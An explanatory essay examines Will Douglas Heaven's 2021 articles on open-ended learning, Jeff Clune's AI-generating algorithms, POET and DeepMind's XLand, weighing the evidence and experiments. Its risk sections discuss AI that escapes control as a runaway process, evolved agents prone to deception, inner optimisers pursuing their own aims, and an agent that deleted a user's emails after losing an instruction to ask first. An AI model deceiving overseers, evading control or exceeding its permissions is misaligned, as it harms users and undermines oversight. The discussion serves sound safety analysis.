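# Will Douglas Heaven's reporting on open-ended learning and AI that generates AI

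## What Heaven reported in 2021

In 2021 the journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote for general readers about a claim that a small group of researchers had been making for some years: artificial intelligence might reach general intelligence by making itself. On this view, people can write a program that invents problems, trains other programs on them and keeps whatever works, then let it run without having to work out the design of an intelligent machine in advance. Heaven is the senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review. He has a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London and previously worked at New Scientist and the BBC.

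Heaven reported the claim in two articles that year. The longer one, *AI is learning how to create itself*, appeared on 27 May. It centres on Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, which reprinted it in full as *Getting AI to create itself* (2021). The second, in July, was about XLand, a 3D game world in which the AI company DeepMind trains its programs. Quanta Magazine had already brought the idea to a wide audience in November 2019 with *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, which covers some of the same software and Clune's case that it could lead to general intelligence.

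Readers of Heaven's two articles need to know a few terms. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, consists of many small computing elements in connected layers. Each connection has a number called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives useful answers, such as the right label for a photograph. An agent, such as a simulated walker on an obstacle course, is a program that observes an environment and acts in it. Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, receives a score called a reward when they go well, and learns to do more of what earned it.

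Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least roughly as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, though writers set the threshold differently. Heaven describes AGI as machines that can "outthink humans", while Quanta Magazine describes it as machines with nearly all human capabilities.

Open-endedness is the least familiar of these ideas, and the whole story depends on it. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex things without a fixed end point, whereas an ordinary machine-learning program finds its answer and stops. The standard example of open-endedness is life on Earth, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe as a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature. They wrote that nobody had yet managed to program such a process. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman later helped build the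 software described at the start of Heaven's feature.

### The May feature

Heaven opens with a stick figure shuffling across a screen in a half crouch, dragging one knee. The figure belongs to the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, a program that Rui Wang of Uber helped to write and likes to leave running overnight. POET makes obstacle courses, checks how well its simulated walkers cope and assigns them their next challenge, with no person involved. Heaven writes that the walkers "aren't learning to do much at all", but he is interested in POET because the software also sets their lessons.

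That is a very long way from a machine that outthinks people, and Heaven spends much of the feature on reasons to think the gap can be closed. He starts with precedents. A decade earlier, image-recognition systems that taught themselves had replaced hand-crafted ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players with strategies that people had not found in centuries of study. At OpenAI, bots playing hide and seek found glitches in the simulated physics of their world and used them to jump over or pass through walls. These are good examples of learning programs surprising their makers, but they are only indirect evidence that a program could choose its own tasks well, because people had fixed the task each time (label the picture, win the game, find the other players).

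The argument has to rely more on an analogy with evolution. "The very simple algorithm of Darwinian evolution produced your brain," Clune tells Heaven, who infers that the process that made intelligence may be simpler than intelligence itself, so researchers could try copying the process. Stanley and colleagues had made much the same case in 2017. Heaven adds that intelligence was never the goal of evolution. It emerged from countless small solutions to problems of survival, each of which left living things able to face the next problem. He suggests that researchers might therefore do better to imitate evolution's aimlessness than the human mind.

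The feature's strongest results are in automated network design. Engineers design the structure of a neural network largely by trial and error. Neural architecture search automates this by generating many designs, testing each and keeping the best. Heaven reports that in 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used it to find a network that beat the best human-designed image recognisers of the time. Google's wider AutoML project also produced EfficientNets, a family of smaller, faster networks that remained highly accurate.

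Those searches rearranged parts that people had already invented. Real's next system, AutoML Zero, started from little more than basic mathematical operations. It assembled a neural network and came up with gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Real was surprised to see it write "the exact six lines" that a programmer would. Heaven notes that AutoML Zero did not rival human designs and did little that a human designer would not have done. The two results together don't support the headline, because the search that beat human designers relied on human parts and AutoML Zero arrived at what humans already had.

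The feature then turns to meta-learning, or learning to learn. The AI systems of 2021 often failed when conditions changed even slightly, and Jane Wang, a researcher at DeepMind, wanted systems that would learn to adapt instead of waiting for engineers to hit on the right method. Heaven describes two techniques:

- Wang's group and a team at OpenAI, working separately, trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, until the activity inside the network itself worked as a reinforcement-learning algorithm.
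- Chelsea Finn and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, nested one learning process inside another. The inner process learns from data and takes a test. The outer process uses the result to adjust how the inner one learns, much as a school inspector might compare teachers by their pupils' marks and correct their methods.

Clune's group extended Finn's technique to deal with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to overwrite old skills when it learns new ones. Their system had to learn more than one task, and it produced a network that used fewer neurons, which left more free for later tasks. Heaven writes that this network beat human-designed versions, and that some of the learning algorithms that were themselves learned also beat human-designed ones. He gives no figures for either comparison and does not name the tests.

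If AI is to design and teach itself, it should also produce its own training data. Clune and his colleagues built what he calls generative teaching networks, which learn to produce data that trains another model well. Heaven describes one that worked from a standard set of handwritten digits and produced hundreds of malformed digits, including the top half of a seven and what looked like two digits run together. Some were hard to read. A model trained on them still recognised real digits well, and Clune wonders whether human intuition about useful training data is wrong.

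Heaven's other example is a pair of robot arms, one of which learned to set harder and harder block-stacking puzzles for the other. MIT Technology Review had covered this work in January 2021. That article survives in a licensed reprint, ETV Bharat's *These virtual robot arms get smarter by training each other* (2021), which carries the magazine's copyright line but no reporter's name, so Heaven's authorship is unconfirmed. Unlike the feature, the earlier article makes clear that the arms existed only in simulation and that the work came from OpenAI, Clune's employer.

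Clune calls an algorithm that would itself learn how to produce general AI an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. Its three parts are network designs, learning algorithms and training environments. Heaven follows this plan closely without using the name. The long-term vision is to hand all three parts to an automated trainer, but Heaven reports that "even Clune is not clear" on what such a system would look like. Clune sometimes talks of a hyper-realistic simulated sandbox, which Heaven says is years away. POET was the closest thing to it that anyone had built.

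Rui Wang says POET was motivated by the paradox that you are more likely to solve a problem if you stop trying to. Heaven illustrates this with butterflies, which exist even though someone who started from a single-celled ancestor and chose every step towards a butterfly would probably never get one. The kneeling stick figure is another example. On flat ground a shuffle was good enough, so the walkers never stood up. Rougher courses forced them to find other ways of moving, and they could then return to flat ground with a better gait. POET has no final course and no high score to beat. Wang finds it hard to imagine AGI coming out of algorithms as long as researchers test them on benchmarks of their own design.

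The last, brief part of the feature is about control. Jane Wang points out that open-endedness means the unexpected, which she finds "both exciting and scary". Clune expects AI-designed networks to be even harder to understand than existing opaque ones, and asks whether they will be harder to check for bias or bad behaviour.

### The July article on XLand

Two months later, Heaven reported on a new example from a much larger laboratory. In XLand, DeepMind's software automatically generates games and adjusts them to suit the agents learning to play. Heaven presented XLand as progress on the approach described in his May feature, calling the work a "small step toward general intelligence" and quoting Clune, who said that it advanced AI-GAs.

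DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (27 July 2021), calls the method "an important step toward creating more general agents". Heaven described it as a smaller step toward a larger goal, general intelligence. An agent that copes with unfamiliar games inside one simulated world can be more general than its predecessors and still be nowhere near general intelligence. DeepMind wrote, more narrowly, that its agents were starting to be generally capable "within this task space". It did mention its mission of "solving intelligence", but Heaven was the one who tied this result to it.

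Heaven also wrongly reported that reinforcement learning improved the part of XLand that sets the tasks. The agents learned that way, but for the task generator DeepMind used population based training, in which a group of agents trains side by side and the settings that generate their tasks mutate according to how well the agents do. The difference is technical, but it matters in an article about AI teaching AI. Heaven's version suggests a teacher that learns from experience as its pupils do, whereas DeepMind used a selection process to tune the generator's settings.

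### Who speaks, and how much Heaven vouches for

All four people quoted in the May feature had a stake in the research. Clune and Rui Wang built POET together at Uber. By 2021 Clune split his time between his university and OpenAI, which had also hired most of his old Uber team. Real was describing his own work at Google, and Jane Wang was a co-inventor of one of the meta-learning methods. Clune also had an interest in the result he was asked about for the July article, because he had coined the term AI-GA and the result made his own programme look good. He seems less directly involved there, though, since DeepMind does not credit him for XLand.

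None of this makes their testimony false. People who build a system know what it does, and Heaven had followed the story for a while. He first spoke to Clune in early 2020, a few weeks after Clune moved to OpenAI, and Clune was happy to discuss his past work but would say almost nothing about the new. But neither article quotes a named outside critic of the claim about AGI. Jane Wang's reservations are about control, and they largely assume that the method works.

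Quanta Magazine did somewhat better in 2019 by including a passage on the drawbacks of evolving neural networks. Risto Miikkulainen of the University of Texas, Stanley's former doctoral adviser, said one of the biggest was the amount of computation required, because random changes may make a network worse before they make it better. The magazine added that most people have a particular problem to solve, and a search for whatever is interesting can lead them away from it. Neither point refutes Clune, and Miikkulainen's history with Stanley means he isn't a fully independent source. But the amount of computation directly affects whether anyone could rerun something like evolution, and Heaven's feature doesn't mention it.

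Heaven's own claims are more modest than the article's title. *AI is learning how to create itself* is an unqualified statement in the present tense, but in the text, POET only "hints at" a new way to make smart machines, in the view of Wang and "a handful of other researchers". The boldest forecast, that an algorithm could bootstrap itself, potentially all the way to AGI, is a quotation from Clune. Heaven himself writes that for now "AGI remains a fantasy", largely because nobody knows how to make it. He also hedges with "wild speculation, perhaps", but he applies this to the hope that self-improving machines could help with climate change or global health, not to the route to AGI.

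Heaven makes some of the argument in his own voice. He states as historical fact that machine-learned solutions keep replacing human-designed ones, which is the main premise of Clune's case, and he calls the search for AI by AI "a paradigm shift" without attributing the judgement to anyone. He is equally firm in dismissing the danger. He writes that the idea of AI that builds better AI belongs to the "myth-making" around the Singularity, the imagined moment when machines improve beyond human control. He calls those who fear it "certain doomsayers", without naming or quoting any, and describes machines that run amok as "a far-off anti-fantasy".

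## The argument for algorithms that produce general intelligence, and the doubts about it

Heaven's feature presents Clune's idea mostly through quotations. The full argument is in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), a paper he wrote while still at Uber. The paper contains more caution than the article about whether the idea will work, and much more worry about what happens if it does. *AI-GAs* compares two main ways of building AGI, which Clune calls general AI.

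Most researchers, Clune writes, are on the manual path. They invent components that intelligence might need, such as ways to store memories, plan ahead or explore, which somebody will later have to combine into a thinking machine. Clune lists nearly 60 candidates, calls the list very partial and asks how many more nobody has thought of. He also worries about combining them, a problem researchers rarely discuss. A component that works well with some others may work badly with the rest. Each may also be a network that nobody fully understands, so engineers would struggle to find the fault in a machine with hundreds of them. The successful attempts he cites had combined around six to thirteen components. He also doubts that science is organised for this work, because it rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year, and combining the components might take something closer to the Apollo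 programme.

Clune instead proposes writing an algorithm that finds and combines the components itself. His argument rests partly on the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let machine learning decide how to use them. From about 2012 they trained whole systems from data, which worked better and suited a wider range of tasks. Clune expects the design of machine-learning systems to follow the same path. The pattern is real, but researchers could already measure success in image recognition, and Clune says nobody knows how to do that for general intelligence.

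He also makes the argument from evolution that he later gave Heaven, calling the AI-GA approach the only one that "we are certain can work" because evolution has already produced the human mind. He objects to people calling the idea an evolutionary approach, though, since an AI-GA could search with gradient descent or some other technique instead of copying evolution's method.

### The three pillars

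Clune calls the three parts of an AI-GA (network designs, learning algorithms and training environments) its pillars. Automated network design was the best developed of the three in 2019, and he spends little time on it.

He describes the same two techniques for learning a learning algorithm as Heaven, but more precisely. In both, a slow outer process shapes a fast inner learner. Finn's method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), keeps the inner learner's rule fixed, usually as gradient descent. The outer process looks for starting weights from which a few steps of that rule are enough to learn any of a range of tasks. Heaven's comparison with a school inspector who corrects teachers' methods is therefore slightly off, because MAML changes the learner's starting weights rather than its learning method.

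With recurrent networks, the outer process trains the weights, which then stay fixed. The network learns a new task only through changes in the activity of its neurons. Clune likes the resemblance to nature, where evolution slowly built brains that learn quickly within one lifetime. On simple reinforcement-learning tasks, such networks had learned to balance trying new things against exploiting what already worked.

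Either way, the network needs a supply of tasks to practise on. If researchers no longer design the learning algorithm, they have to design the tasks instead, and Clune suggests automating that too. He considers generated environments the least studied of the three pillars and probably the hardest. Programs that improve by playing against themselves already produce some of their own training, but only within a fixed environment. He writes that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

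### Why Clune would not aim at intelligence directly

Clune thinks it is unrealistic to define intelligence and then reward the generator for environments that make learners more intelligent. Philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to agree on a definition or measure of intelligence. Even a good measure would be a poor guide, because when the goal is distant it would usually give no signal or a misleading one.

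He illustrates the missing signal with an example from Stanley and Lehman. Suppose someone tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that did best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail, so the scores wouldn't show which ones were closer to the goal until the breeder had something about as clever as a child.

A misleading signal, which researchers call deception, is worse. The score rises for a while but leads the search to a mediocre solution, where any small change lowers the score. POET's kneeling walkers got stuck this way on flat ground. Clune sees the same problem in the history of technology, since the microwave oven came out of work on radar, and a funder who rewarded engineers for heating food faster would never have got them to invent it.

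Clune would have the algorithm keep inventing varied challenges and solving them, expecting that general AI will eventually emerge as the solution to one. Similarly, in nature, gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, which create one for the microbes that live inside them. Lehman and Stanley had shown that a search that rewarded only new behaviour and ignored the goal could solve problems on which goal-driven search got stuck. Clune doesn't think novelty alone is enough. He wants algorithms that also keep the best performer of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one, and let a solution developed for one task take over another task.

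The bacteria example is a good argument against aiming straight at a remote target, but it does not show that a search without a target will reach general intelligence. Clune concedes that an open-ended algorithm might produce new music forever and never produce general AI. He also accepts that targets work when the learner is already close to the goal, so a lot depends on where the search begins. A model trained on human writing can already answer some test questions, so researchers can learn more from its scores than from the bacteria's, although those scores could still be deceptive.

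Clune thinks the AI-GA path is more likely to produce general AI first, but he has "high uncertainty" about this and says either path could get there first. Elsewhere in the paper he calls the two "roughly equally promising", and he expects the manual path to yield better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. He thinks even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of AI-GAs getting there first would justify more funding than the little they were receiving. Heaven's feature includes none of these judgements.

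### Could anyone afford it?

Evolution produced intelligence once, with the resources of a whole planet. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examined whether we can infer anything from that about a computer program. It was published seven years before Clune's paper, in reply to earlier writers who drew similar lessons from evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence comes from a biased sample. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced intelligence, anyone able to wonder about the odds would live on one of those planets. Our existence therefore does not by itself show that evolution produces intelligence easily. They still find that the history of life on Earth rules out many of the ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, and that it should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.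 But under some reasonable assumptions about how to correct for the bias, the evolution of intelligence on Earth could still have required extreme luck.

They also estimate the computing power needed to rerun evolution. By their rough count, the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any one time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature, so it would need 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9, or 10^37, operations a second. With cruder or more detailed neuron models, their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and they calculated that another century of growth at the historical rate would not close the gap.

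Engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did. They have electricity and needn't reinvent the chemistry of the cell, and they could skip the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think such savings would be large but cannot say whether they would amount to "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from 10^37, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would have put the job well within the capacity of a 2012 supercomputer, while a saving of five would have left it far beyond one.

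Clune agrees that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and says that the lack of computing power gives the manual path an advantage. But he argues that researchers can work out which features of evolution mattered and copy only those. He predicts that this will reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, though he gives no specific estimate. We know that evolution works because it ran in full, and nobody knows which parts were essential. The more of it researchers leave out to save computation, the less confident they can be that the rest will work, a difficulty Clune doesn't address.

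### What to reward, and whose world to simulate

A program that generates environments needs a way to tell good ones from bad. "I do not have an answer," Clune writes, and he expects that none of his ideas will simply work. He suggests starting by rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments master it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if it is hard enough to teach them something. A speed-up would show that the new problem had something in common with the old ones, so rewarding it would discourage arbitrary puzzles. But intelligence is not part of either condition, and a long series of slightly different obstacle courses could meet both.

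The best-known defence of open-endedness since then comes from Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error the observer should expect in predicting the item produced at time T, having watched only up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

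- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later time T′ at which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Watching for longer always helps.

A television showing random static does not count as novel, because once the observer has recognised the static, nothing that follows is harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels does not count as learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

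The definition is useful because it rules out mere noise, but what counts as interesting still depends on which errors the observer cares about. Hughes and colleagues choose human observers, and they propose that foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of human data, should help judge what people would find new and interesting. This is the most practical answer yet to Clune's question, and it relies on human knowledge far more than an algorithm that starts from almost nothing would. Clune had allowed for this by suggesting that the environment generator have access to the internet, so that it could set problems from textbooks or ask agents to imitate what people do in videos.

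They argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because by definition it would go on making discoveries that no human could match. This argument, which their title summarizes, does not show that open-ended search is the way to build one. They believe that combining open-ended search with foundation models is the fastest route, but they support this with a sketch of promising research directions. They also acknowledge that POET and a later DeepMind agent in the XLand series stop producing anything new once they have exhausted their simulated worlds.

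Agents trained in invented worlds might become clever in ways that are no use in ours. Clune replies that a truly general intelligence could presumably learn to communicate with us and cope with our world, and that an alien one would be fascinating anyway. But this assumes that invented worlds would produce general intelligence, which is the point in dispute. His suggestion that researchers restrict the generator to worlds with realistic physics is more helpful.

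Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, called the agenda natural to pursue but suspected that the complexity of the real world had been crucial to evolution and would be very hard to simulate. No experiment has settled the question, and Shulman and Bostrom instead think a world designed to reward abstract reasoning might well produce intelligence more efficiently than a faithful copy of nature, where intelligence is only one of many ways to survive.

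Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a more radical objection in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, arguing that no algorithm could ever reach AGI or produce truly open-ended evolution. Intelligent creatures notice new opportunities in their surroundings, such as a new use for an object. Roli and colleagues say that only living organisms can deal with such uses, and algorithms cannot, because nobody can list them all in advance. This inference is weak, because a search program can come across a use that nobody listed, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek bots did when they exploited faults in their simulated physics. Roli and colleagues also say that an agent must want something before it can choose its own goals. That is a better challenge to Clune, who hopes the right environments will produce wants in his agents but does not explain how.

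### The risks in the article and in the paper

Most of the doubts about safety in Heaven's article come from Jane Wang. She calls open-endedness both scary and exciting, and notes that not all surprises are good. Heaven adds that AI becomes harder to control if the goal is for it to do what nobody anticipated. But he puts her worries, and Clune's questions about bias and bad behaviour, after he dismisses the idea of runaway machines. He writes that such machines are not what "any of these researchers have in mind", because their work is "very much focused on making today's AI better".

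None of them wants machines to turn on people, but the description of the work is wrong for Clune. In a paper published two years before the feature, he wrote that AI-GA research is by definition "attempting to create a runaway process" that ends in intelligence superior to ours, and he called this the largest ethical concern specific to such research.

Clune worries about a sudden jump. A laboratory could run a large computation many times with little result, then add one missing ingredient and set off an open-ended process without realising it until afterwards. Clune thinks this is unlikely to happen soon and expects plenty of warning signs, but he considers it much more conceivable than on the manual path, and concludes that it makes AI-GA research "more dangerous". A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter thought a smoother course was more likely, in which the process yields steadily better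 learning algorithms, one of them tries to deceive people and fails, and researchers fix the problem or stop. That would be reassuring if the early attempts at deception were clumsy enough to catch.

The paper warns just as bluntly that people who don't build a system piece by piece have less say over its values. A researcher who copied nature's ruthless competition might end up with an AI prone to violence, hatred and deception, because those traits helped it win. Somebody would have a reason to take that approach if it turned out to be the fastest route to general intelligence, or if people merely believed it was. Clune is more hesitant about opacity, the risk Heaven chose to report, because he thinks any very powerful network may be so hard to understand that it hardly matters how people made it.

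Heaven does not mention suffering. Animals suffered enormously as human intelligence evolved, and if simulated agents can feel, an algorithm modelled on evolution might cause the same suffering on purpose-built hardware. Clune asks whether society should ban such research. He knew that many colleagues would find the question fantastical and wrote that raising it was risky for his career.

Clune offered little remedy beyond more safety research and closer contact with safety researchers. Shah complained about this, and noted that the plan closely resembles mesa-optimisation, a problem safety researchers already feared, in which a training process produces a system that pursues its own aims. The difference is that Clune would produce a powerful inner optimiser deliberately.

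A year later, Clune took up the problem himself in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), which separates what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents want. Control can fail wherever these differ. If we imagine evolution as a project to create beneficial intelligence, it rewarded only survival and reproduction, and humans ended up wanting food and sex, which they now pursue in ways that do little for survival or reproduction. Unusually, Ecoffet and colleagues do not think these differences are all bad. Much of what people value, including justice and art, came from humans going beyond what evolution rewarded, so a designer might want agents to do the same. The idea is attractive, but people can judge evolution's unintended results favorably because they are themselves among those results.

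More recently, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) developed Wang's remark into a nearly formal argument. Under DeepMind's definition, a novel system will always go on to produce things that today's observer predicts less well, so a safety check passed today may not hold for later products. This conclusion is sound, but it concerns an observer who stops watching. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting, so the argument supports continual checks. The paper's real-life example is weaker. An agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first, but an agent with one fixed task could fail in the same way.

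Hughes and colleagues find the same definition somewhat reassuring, because a system whose products people could no longer learn from would not count as open-ended for those people. But the system could keep running even if it no longer met the definition.

Clune explains in the 2019 paper why he published it. He says that the decision was not easy and that very intelligent people disagreed with him. He believes that technology does more good than harm, though he admits that this one could be an exception. He thinks society is better off knowing about the path and its dangers than leaving them to a few experts. He also finds it hard to imagine that people would leave the fastest route to AI unexplored, so they may as well prepare. The last two reasons are decent grounds for telling the world about AI-GAs, but much weaker grounds for urging more scientists to work on them, which the paper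 also does. For that, Clune has to rely on his general faith in technology.

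## What the experiments showed

Nobody had built an AI-GA when Heaven wrote his articles, so the evidence came from programs that automated parts of one. Most of it concerned generating training environments, which Clune thought was the hardest part. Researchers also tested POET and XLand with components removed or replaced. These comparisons are more useful than videos of clever behavior because they show which components the results depended on.

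### POET and its obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, started with a flat course and a two-legged walker whose neural network had random weights. The walker earned points for moving forward and lost 100 for falling. POET then repeated three steps:

1. It copied courses whose walkers had scored at least 200 and randomly altered the stumps, gaps, steps or roughness. It kept a new course only if a walker scored between 50 and 300 there, so that the course was neither too hard nor too easy, and it favoured courses unlike those it had already made.
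2. It trained each walker on its own course. Every training step tried 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network and moved the weights towards the versions that scored well.
3. It tried walkers from all the other courses on each course. If a visitor did better than the resident, either at once or after one training step, a copy of the visitor took over.

POET ran up to 20 courses at a time and retired the oldest to make room for new ones. Heaven describes Rui Wang leaving it running on his laptop overnight, but the three main runs in the 2019 paper each took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

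Wang and colleagues first tested whether a walker could learn POET's courses without POET. They took five courses that POET had invented and solved, and ran the same training method from scratch five times on each. To count as successful, a walker had to reach the end and score 230. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, which earned them a few points and avoided the penalty for falling. The training method was sound, since it had already done well on the standard version of this problem, where the obstacles were milder.

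The next comparison broke each hard course into easier ones, as a teacher would. The walker started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200 the obstacles grew a little, until they matched a course that POET had solved. Wang and colleagues chose 18 target courses at three levels of difficulty and made five attempts at each. At the hardest level, the widest gaps were at least twice as wide as in the standard version and the ground was at least four and a half times as rough. The curriculum often reached the easiest targets but fell short on the two harder levels.

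This comparison favoured POET in two ways. First, all the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and it was never given a course chosen by someone else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. Second, the curriculum received as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target, not counting POET's simultaneous training on other courses. Someone using POET to get a walker for one particular course would have to run that additional training too.

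Wang and colleagues tested transfer more cleanly, by running POET three more times with the third step switched off and everything else unchanged. No walker in those runs solved a course of the hardest kind, while walkers in every normal run solved some. About half of all attempts to replace a resident walker in the normal runs succeeded, although the team later found that noisy scores had let through some replacements that were no better.

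Heaven writes that "random switching of environments was essential", and describes an agent moving to a new environment whenever it succeeds or gets stuck. POET altered its courses at random but transferred walkers between them selectively. It compared the candidates for each course and copied one across only if it beat the walker already there. Runs without transfer did much worse even though their courses were still randomly altered, so variety alone was not enough.

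The kneeling walker that Heaven describes shows what transfer added. At iteration 400, POET copied the flat course, added small stumps, and placed a copy of the kneeling walker on it. The copy kept tripping, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tried it on the flat course, where it beat the original. After 3,000 iterations, the upright walker scored 349 there, against 309 for a kneeling walker trained equally long without transfer.

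POET could not have gone on like this forever. Its courses varied in only five ways, each with a maximum, and the walker's body never changed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, made four changes to deal with these and other problems:

- A second neural network drew the terrain, which allowed far more varied shapes than a fixed menu of stumps and gaps.
- POET judged a course to be new if it ranked the existing walkers in a new order. A high-stepping walker might come last on flat ground and first among stumps, for example. This measure needs no knowledge of obstacle courses, so in principle researchers could use it in any domain.
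- A visiting walker had to beat the resident's best score from its last five, both before and after a training step.
- The team introduced a general measure of whether a system was still producing anything new.

They called the result the most open-ended demonstration by an algorithm to date. It was still a two-legged figure on a two-dimensional course.

Heaven also mentions PAIRED, a program from Berkeley that generated mazes. Two agents tried each maze, and PAIRED measured its usefulness by the gap between the first agent's best score and the second's average score. The first agent trained to widen this gap and the second to close it. An impossible maze was no use to the first agent, because neither agent could score on it. POET's limits of 50 and 300 served a similar purpose, but a person had to choose them.

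### How XLand worked

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each XLand task from a world, a game and a set of other players. A world was a landscape of tiles and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carried a gadget that could freeze an object for five seconds or send an object or another player back to its starting place.

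Each player's goal in a game was a logical condition. The conditions used a few relations, such as being near, holding, seeing or being on something, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A player earned one point for every moment its condition was true, and a round lasted 900 moments, or two minutes at normal speed. Players knew their own goals but not anyone else's.

Hide and seek needs just two conditions:

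- **Seeker:** see(me, opponent)
- **Hider:** not(see(opponent, me))

Both players' scores depend on whether the seeker can see the hider. If the hider is in view for 300 of the 900 moments, the seeker scores 300 and the hider scores 600. Exactly one of them earns a point at every moment, so the game is purely competitive. If the hider instead earned points for being seen, both players would want the same thing and the game would be purely cooperative.

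Stooke and colleagues calculated that small edits like this produce more than 10^37 two-player games. That figure overstates XLand's variety, because fetching a purple sphere and fetching a yellow one count as different goals, even though an agent that can do one can probably do the other.

Most tasks in such a large space would teach a beginner nothing. The software therefore tested each task it proposed by having the agent play ten rounds and a player that acted at random play another ten. It kept the task only if the agent seldom scored highly but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly.

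What counts as "highly" or "badly" should change as an agent improves, so each agent had its own cutoffs. DeepMind tuned these by population based training, which compared the agents from time to time. If one did at least as well as another on every measure, and better on at least one, copies of its network and cutoffs replaced the other's, with random changes to the copied cutoffs. Heaven mistook this selection process for reinforcement learning. Stooke and colleagues called a separate process an example of an AI-GA. It evolved landscapes alongside a learner to supply worlds for training and testing.

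DeepMind repeated the procedure for five generations. Each generation began with new networks that learned to imitate the best agent of the previous one before learning further on their own. The best agents from earlier generations remained as opponents and partners. In the first two generations, an agent that had made its goal true earned its next point by making the goal false again, and so on. This encouraged agents to handle objects and see what happened, whereas under the ordinary reward an agent that was already scoring had a reason to leave everything alone.

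### What the XLand agents could do

DeepMind reported that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. That took 200 billion steps of experience, equivalent to more than 800 years of play at normal speed. The best agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a human could solve, even though it had not trained on the test games or worlds.

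"Some reward" could mean a single point out of a possible 900. Agents from two generations both earned some reward in a test that asked them to stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The best fourth-generation agent repeatedly picked the ball up and dropped it, earning points while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent came much closer to solving the task by throwing the ball up the slope and blocking it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the round.

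Other measures were more demanding. On nine tenths of the test games, the final agent reached at least 82 per cent of a reference score, and its median was 112 per cent. The reference was an estimate of the best possible play based on other trained agents, so a score could exceed 100 per cent. These figures don't compare the agent with people. On 42 tasks that researchers wrote by hand, it averaged 585 points out of 900.

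When Stooke and colleagues gave agents unfiltered tasks instead of selected ones, performance on the harder part of the test fell by about 65 per cent. Removing the selection among agents lowered performance by about 20 per cent. The first result supports Clune's third pillar more strongly than the agents' tricks do, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But people had built the supply of tasks, so the result supports only the fairly modest claim that learners do better when software picks problems of the right difficulty from a large supply.

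In one test, the target was on a high ledge with no ramp, although every training world had ramps to its upper levels. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the throwing may have been a general habit of moving objects around when there was no obvious way to proceed, and DeepMind wrote that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental". The agent did identify the slab as a usable ramp once it had landed. It failed when a task needed several ramps, and when a target lay across a chasm it fell in and stayed there, having never encountered a pit it couldn't leave.

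Hide and seek is a better example of skill carrying over. The game was not in the training set, but researchers pitted 13 versions of the final agent, from early to late in training, against each other, and the later ones were better at both hiding and seeking. The agents had practised some of the component skills, though, because some training games rewarded an agent for seeing another player who was pursuing a different goal.

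Heaven's July article reported that the XLand agents adapted to difficult new tasks in 30 minutes, while agents without the XLand training could not learn them "at all". Both statements match DeepMind's announcement, but the paper's results are more qualified. Stooke and colleagues gave the XLand agent and a fresh one 100 million steps of training on each of a set of handwritten tasks. The fresh agent learned some of the tasks but scored nothing on most, and averaged 9 per cent of the maximum points. The XLand agent averaged 39 per cent before this training and 77 per cent after it.

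The 100 million steps took half an hour on DeepMind's hardware, but at normal speed they would take about five months of non-stop play. The fresh agent had only those steps to learn from, while the other had already trained for 200 billion. The comparison shows that the earlier training was useful for new tasks, which is an important result, but it does not show that learning any one of them this way required less training in total.

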